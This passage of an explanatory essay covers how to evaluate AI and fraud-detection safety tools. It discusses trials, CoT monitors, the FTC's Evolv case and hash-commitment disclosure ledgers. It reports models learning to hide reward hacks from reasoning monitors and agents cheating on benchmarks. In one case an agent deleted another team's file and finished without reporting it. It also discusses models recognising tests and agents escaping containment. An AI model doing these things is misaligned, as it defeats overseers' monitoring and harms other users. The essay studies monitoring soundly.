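None of these methods measures whether harm falls once people act on the alarms. To measure that, a company could run a stepped-wedge trial, introducing the monitor to its teams or products in random order. Reviewers would need to audit random transcripts from every team, with or without the monitor, and count the real cases themselves, because, as with the fraud detector, the number of cases the tool reports can't be the outcome.

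This method would capture effects that the others miss, including staff who ignore alarms and users who stop trying, but it is the hardest to do well. In the audit example, real cases occurred in 1 transcript in 4,000. Detecting a halving of that rate with 80% power would require auditing about 188,000 transcripts in each group. If the company instead counted any unauthorised action, however small, and these occurred in 1 transcript in 100, it would need about 4,700 in each group to detect the same relative reduction. Users blocked by one product may also switch to another, and a new model may arrive halfway through the rollout. The company must also be willing to leave some teams without the new monitor for a while, which is easier to defend if the old checks stay on everywhere.

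Evidence of this kind is more common for ordinary computer security. In 2024, James Bono and colleagues at Microsoft, which sells a generative AI assistant for security teams, reported that organisations adopting the assistant resolved incidents about 30% faster on average. They used records from live operations, an advantage over a laboratory exercise, but acknowledged that they could not show the assistant was the cause because of unobserved differences between adopters and others.

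Even a correct estimate would leave the effect on harm unclear, because the average time to close an incident can fall even if serious incidents take as long as before. Suppose a team handles 100 serious incidents that take 10 hours each. With an assistant, it still spends 10 hours on each one but also starts logging 50 trivial alerts that take an hour each. The average falls by 30%, from 10 hours to 7. A study of breaches, or of the damage attackers did before anyone stopped them, would come closer to measuring what the buyer cares about.

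### When the measure improves and the behaviour gets worse

A safety tool can also change what it measures. Google described an example in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run, the developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here, which researchers call a reward hack, is a way of scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

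- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the difference between the runs. Google did not use the run for any model it released.

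As a rough calculation, suppose that the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means it took 1,260 in a similar period at the end. The number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A monitor reading the reasoning would have reported a 10% improvement, and a cruder one that counted suspicious words would have reported 61%, even though the highest recall either could reach had fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%.

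Google could tell the difference because it also examined the solutions, which gave it a second measure of the same behaviour. Anyone who uses a falling number of alarms as evidence that a model is safer should do the same. The number of correct alarms is the number of cases multiplied by recall, so it falls both when models behave better and when they get better at going unnoticed. Planted cases can help separate the two if they include silent shortcuts.

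Researchers had reason to expect this result. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a weaker model (GPT-4o) was far better at detecting shortcuts by a stronger one (o3-mini) when it read that model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions and outputs. Using the monitor in training improved behaviour when the training pressure was light, but under heavier pressure the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

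A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could lose recall from one model to the next even if nobody changes the monitor or penalises anything in the reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Recall figures therefore go out of date quickly, and a developer that quotes one should state which model it came from. The risk of losing recall is a large part of Anthropic's case for reading internal activity, but the same test applies to that method because training could in principle put pressure on internal activity too.

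### A common yardstick

A developer measuring its own models can choose the tasks, the definition of cheating and when to publish. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, removes most of this choice by testing each model on the same private tasks and publishing every result. Its reward-hacking benchmark reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which the agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

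| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Such a list is much better evidence than a company's story about an honest agent or a critic's story about a dishonest one, because it has a denominator and the models' makers did not choose the cases. Luck cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The order at the top is less certain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and if that came to 1,000 runs per model, the ranges around 0.8% and 1.1% would overlap, at about 0.3% to 1.6% and 0.5% to 2.0%.

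The average also does not show how cheating varies by task. A score of 8.0% could mean that a model cheats in 8% of runs whatever the task, or that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a company's risk depends on whether it uses the model for those two kinds of task.

AISI's rates for cheating on cybersecurity tasks were mostly higher, between 7.8% and 14.1%, but they covered older models and used a different definition, so the two lists should not be combined. Neither list measures a safety tool directly. Google's newer models cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they differ from it in size, training and purpose, and the tracker's results don't show which change was responsible. A developer could isolate the effect of a safety measure by submitting two versions of one model that differ only in that measure. The results would also be more convincing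 if the testers checked whether the models had recognised the test, because the Opus 4.6 audit found Claude doing this without saying so.

### Catastrophes too rare to measure

Developers may object that the harms they care about most, such as an AI system escaping control or helping someone build a weapon, are too rare to compare outcomes with and without a safety tool. They are right about direct measurement. Suppose a monitor cuts the chance of a catastrophe at a company from 2% a year to 1%. Detecting that reduction with 80% power would take about 2,300 company-years with the monitor and as many without it. Five years without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety, since even at an average rate of 60 catastrophes per century, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in five years.

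A catastrophe usually needs several things to go wrong in turn, however, and most of those happen often enough to measure or can be staged. Suppose that agents at a company make ten serious attempts a year to get out of their isolated environments, that the monitor misses 20% of them, and that containment fails in 5% of the attempts it misses. The expected number of undetected escapes is

10 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1 per year

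If a better monitor misses only 10%, the number falls to 0.05. Random audits and planted cases can supply the first two numbers, and tests by hired attackers can supply the third. The July break-in should be included in the same calculation, as a case in which several steps did go wrong.

Multiplying the failure rates of the monitor and containment is risky when their failures have a common cause. An agent skilful enough to get past the monitor may also be skilful enough to get past containment. If containment fails in half of the attempts that the monitor misses, the expected number of undetected escapes is one a year, ten times the figure from multiplying, although containment may still perform very well in tests against ordinary attempts. Tests of containment should therefore use the few attempts that got past the monitor, which a company could collect from its audits.

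Testers can check a monitor for AI misbehaviour by staging misbehaviour for it to catch, much as they would test a smoke alarm with smoke. This makes it unlike fire insurance, to which officials compared the American phone-records programme. But testers can't stage every kind of misbehaviour, and a future model may misbehave in a way that none of them has thought of. A test can therefore give far stronger evidence that a monitor would fail in a catastrophe than that it would work.

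## Reporting rules and decisions under weak evidence

Most people who make decisions about an AI tool can't run tests on it and have only what its operator chooses to publish. The operator could make that information much more useful with little extra work, because it already has most of the numbers.

### What an informative claim contains

Suppose the invented benefits agency replaced its five fraud stories with this statement:

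> Last year the detector flagged 250 of the 100,000 claims in ten offices, and investigators found intentional fraud in 200 of them. Auditors also checked 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims and found fraud in 16. The auditors think our older checks would have stopped 150 of the 200 in time. Before we switched the detector on, we filed our plan for comparing these offices with the other ten. The state auditor has all the case files.

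From this a reader can work out that precision is 80%, that the detector missed about 800 frauds, and that the agency caught about 50 more than it would have without the detector.

Michigan's wrong findings of fraud showed why the word "intentional" matters. Definitions also show what a count leaves out. The glossary to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of software flaws defines a flaw as patched if a patch landed after Anthropic reported it. This excludes flaws the maintainers had already fixed but includes any they later fixed without reading the report.

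Filing the plan in advance holds the agency to the outcomes it chose and lets readers notice when a study is never published. The UK's Evaluation Task Force has launched a single website for evaluations from across government. Readers can use such a register to spot missing studies only if departments enter each study before they know its results.

When an alarm is raised, the agency should record what would probably have happened to the case without it. If an investigator notes that day that the claim was already on the list for the spring tax check, the note is better evidence than the investigator's memory a year later.

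### Hash commitments

An operator that promises to report every case can quietly drop the embarrassing ones. Hash commitments make this harder. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. With a good function, nobody knows how to recover the document from the string or find a second document with the same string. An operator can therefore publish the string now, keep the document secret, and prove later that it had that document when it published the string.

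Anthropic does this for the software flaws that its Claude models find:

1. Staff put the details of a flaw into a file with a fixed format. The file includes the project, the place in the code, the severity ratings so far and the steps that reproduce the problem.
2. They run the file through a standard hash function, SHA-3-512, and publish the result in a public ledger with a date. One entry dated 1 November 2026 begins 7a7d464d009b. Outsiders could see that it existed and that Anthropic had not yet reported the flaw, but nothing else.
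3. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, the ledger also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
4. When the maintainers' time to fix the flaw runs out, Anthropic names the project and publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through SHA-3-512 and check that the result matches the ledger.

If Anthropic publishes the hash before the maintainers reply, it can't know whether they will accept the report. It also says it never removes a hash, so a report that went badly still has an entry.

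The benefits agency could publish a hash of each alarm's file on the day of the alarm, before anyone investigates. If it then told five stories, readers would see that 245 other files had not been disclosed. The agency would need to add a long random string to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could uncover a short record, such as a claim number and the word "fraud", by hashing every possibility until one matched.

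The method can't reveal a case that nobody committed. Anthropic's ledger covers only findings that it has reported or plans to report, which is about a fifth of the candidates. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) noticed in June that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, a flaw Anthropic had announced at the launch of Project Glasswing. The flaw is on the dashboard now. But Garrity could spot the gap only because Anthropic had announced the flaw, and companies don't usually announce their failures.

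The commitment dates are another weakness. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. According to Garrity, the ledger had received only two bulk updates as of early September. An outsider can therefore be sure only that a hash existed by the day somebody independent saw it. If Anthropic adds an entry after the maintainers have replied, the hash proves nothing about what Anthropic expected them to say. Sending each hash to an outside timestamping service on the day it is computed would solve this.

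Withdrawn entries are harder to interpret because when Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the commitment date. Claude may have been wrong, the flaw may already have been known, or staff may have edited the file and given it a new entry. An operator could hide bad results by withdrawing them, though there is no sign that Anthropic has. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing withdrawn files once they are harmless.

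A sealed entry also needs a firm opening date, so that readers can tell whether publication is delayed or has been abandoned. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the current 90-day limit will fall for flaws reported from January 2027, to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, but Anthropic may extend either. In June, Garrity counted ten findings still sealed after 90 days.

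A hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that its contents are true or what would have happened without the tool. With reliable dates, a ledger could help estimate the latter, because the share of sealed flaws that other people report while they are still sealed directly measures the current rate of rediscovery. Garrity mentions one such case, an OpenSSL flaw that another team, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

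### What authorities already require

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective advertising claim before publishing it. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company must have the tests. Otherwise, the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis by considering, among other things, the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable.

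Under the FTC's policy, the evidence a company needs depends on what it claims, so counterfactual evidence is not always required. A vendor that says its detector flagged 200 frauds needs records of 200 frauds. If it says the detector cut losses by $600,000, it needs evidence of what the losses would have been without it. The FTC also holds companies to what an advertisement reasonably implies, so a vendor that advertises five vivid catches might have to show that they are typical. The policy is for advertisers, so it does little about a minister who praises a department's own detector.

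In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv, whose AI-powered scanners screen people for weapons at schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons and would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

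The stabbing doesn't show how often the scanner misses a large knife, or whether a metal detector would have caught that one. The 50% figure is more informative. Very few pupils carry weapons, so nearly all alarms are false at any setting. The figure presumably means, then, that about half of the people walking through set off an alarm. In a school of 1,000 pupils where one has a knife, staff would have to search about 500 people to find it.

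The FTC also objected that Evolv had advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". It alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment behind the report and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The board that reviewed the American phone-records programme let the agencies correct its facts without showing them its conclusions. A similar rule would have made it harder for Evolv to influence the report.

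Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) allows Evolv to make claims about accuracy, false alarms, speed or labour costs only if it has sound evidence for them "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". Evolv therefore can't rely on its best test and ignore the others. The order also covers comparisons with metal detectors, so Evolv needs data on metal detectors to make those claims. It would need evidence that schools with scanners have fewer stabbings only if it claimed that they do.

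Evolv said the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core effectiveness of its products (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*). That description is generous to Evolv, because the FTC alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells evaluators to consider experiments first when estimating the counterfactual, and to rule out only those that are not feasible or appropriate. Officials can often control who gets a digital tool and when, so they can randomise who has access, when access starts, or who gets training and encouragement to use a tool that everyone has. They should also document precisely how the work is done before the tool is introduced.

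If no experiment is possible, the guidance suggests methods such as difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity. Regression discontinuity compares cases on either side of a cut-off. If the benefits agency screened only claims above $1,000, evaluators could compare claims of $1,010 with claims of $990, which should hardly differ except in whether they were screened.

The guidance also permits methods that trace how a tool produced its results without measuring the size of the effect. These may be the only feasible methods in a complicated reform, but a department could use them to go back to picking favourable cases. The guidance also doesn't stop ministers from publishing totals without a comparison. Two months after the government last updated it, the Cabinet Office announced its £480 million of recovered fraud alongside an AI tool, without estimating what its older procedures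 would have recovered.

In September, American AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump under which an independent external auditor assesses whether their safety controls are working (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

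The companies have not promised counterfactual evidence. An auditor could truthfully report that a monitor is working on the grounds that it runs and raises alarms, without estimating how much it misses or what the older checks would have caught. A company that wants a more useful audit could require random checks and planted cases in the auditor's contract.

### When to adopt, and when to run a trial

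Someone still has to decide before good evidence exists. Let *p* be the chance that a tool is useful, *B* the yearly gain if it is, and *H* the yearly loss if it isn't, all compared with carrying on as before. *H* includes the licence, staff time and the harm to people whom the tool wrongly accuses. On average, adopting the tool is better than doing nothing if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

or, equivalently, if p is greater than H ÷ (B + H).

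Suppose another state's agency is considering using the fraud detector for five years, and that it would gain $2 million a year if the detector is useful and lose $1 million a year if it isn't. The agency should adopt it only if *p* is above a third. Five stories picked from 10,000 claims leave *p* at about its starting value of 20%. Adopting the detector everywhere would therefore lose an expected $400,000 a year (0.2 × $2 million − 0.8 × $1 million), or $2 million over five years.

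The agency could instead run a trial for a year in half of its offices, chosen by lot, and then use the detector everywhere or drop it. Suppose that the trial has an 80% chance of recognising a useful detector and a 5% chance of approving a useless one, and that the audits cost $200,000. The expected results are:

- Using the detector in half the offices for a year: −$0.20 million
- Audits: −$0.20 million
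- Four years of a useful detector that passes the trial (0.2 × 0.8 × 4 × $2 million): +$1.28 million
- Four years of a useless detector that passes by luck (0.8 × 0.05 × 4 × $1 million): −$0.16 million

The total is $720,000. The next best choice is to do nothing, which is worth zero, so the trial is worth the full $720,000 to the agency. The 20% starting probability was a guess, but with these figures a trial is the best choice for any starting probability between about 11% and 59%.

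The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Change to the example | Adopt everywhere now | Trial first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.0 million | +$0.7 million | Trial |
| A useless detector loses only $0.1 million a year | +$1.6 million | +$1.2 million | Adopt now |
| A useless detector loses $5 million a year | −$18 million | −$1.5 million | Neither |
| The trial offices can't leave the contract for five years | −$2.0 million | −$0.6 million | Neither |
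| The detector already has a 70% chance of being useful | +$5.5 million | +$4.8 million | Adopt now |

When a mistake would have minor consequences, even a disappointing trial would leave adoption at about break-even. The result could hardly change the decision, so the trial isn't worth running. When a mistake would have severe consequences, half the offices are too many for a first test, and the agency could begin with silent running instead. In the fourth row, the problem is the contract, and the agency should negotiate a way out of it before testing anything.

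The second column assumes that nobody would find out that the detector was useless. If that became obvious after a year, adopting everywhere at once would be worth $1.2 million, more than the trial. But a useless detector still produces catches, and Michigan's system made wrong findings for almost two years. A short pilot without a comparison group helps detect only frequent problems. The Evolv order gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts but excluded those that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days. A month is long enough to notice constant false alarms, but it will almost never reveal a missed gun.

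### Delay and double standards

People who want a tool quickly object that a trial delays protection. In the example, the detector has only a 20% chance of being useful. If it is useful, the delay costs $1 million because half the offices wait a year for it. The objection is much stronger when an attack is under way and waiting a month could be disastrous.

People who favour randomising start dates usually argue that limited capacity forces a staggered start anyway. Claude Mythos Preview also had a staggered start, though mainly for security reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was adding another 150 organisations to the first 50 or so. But Anthropic chose its partners and began with some of the largest technology companies, so comparing the first 50 with the next 150 would partly measure differences in size and wealth. If Anthropic had assigned start dates at random within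 the second group, it could have compared how quickly early and late starters repaired serious flaws. The capacity argument is weaker for a tool that a vendor can switch on for every customer overnight, and a trial of such a tool has to justify the delay it causes.

Officials may also demand strict evidence only for tools they dislike. A manager who opposes the fraud detector may insist on a randomised trial, although nobody tested the spring tax check. Some difference in standards is right, because software that can stop a family's income has a larger *H* than software that sorts the post. The agency can separate good reasons from prejudice by setting the standard for each level of harm before considering any particular tool, and by publishing a list of everything it has adopted with the evidence it required. The FTC has a related problem. It stopped making public, industry-wide demands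 for evidence because they were costly and did little for enforcement, and now questions companies one at a time in private. This is probably more efficient, but outsiders cannot easily see whether the FTC is stricter with some companies than with others.

### A checklist for reading a success story

1. Decide what the story is supposed to prove. If the claim is only that the tool can do something, one genuine case that is hard to achieve by luck is enough.
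2. Ask whether anyone outside the organisation has checked that the event happened as described.
3. Find out who chose the case, and from how many. If the operator has the total and won't publish it, assume that the hidden figure is on the low side.
4. Estimate how often a worthless tool would produce a story like this one.
5. Name the most likely alternative, such as a tax check or another scanner, and ask whether it would have worked in time.
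6. Look for the costs that the story omits, including false alarms, missed cases and people who had to wait longer.
7. Look for a comparison group, and for a plan that the organisation published before it knew the results.
8. Imagine the same evidence for the opposite conclusion, and check that you would give it the same weight.
9. Work out what you would lose if you believed the story and it was wrong. If the loss is small and you can reverse the decision, go ahead. Otherwise ask for a trial.
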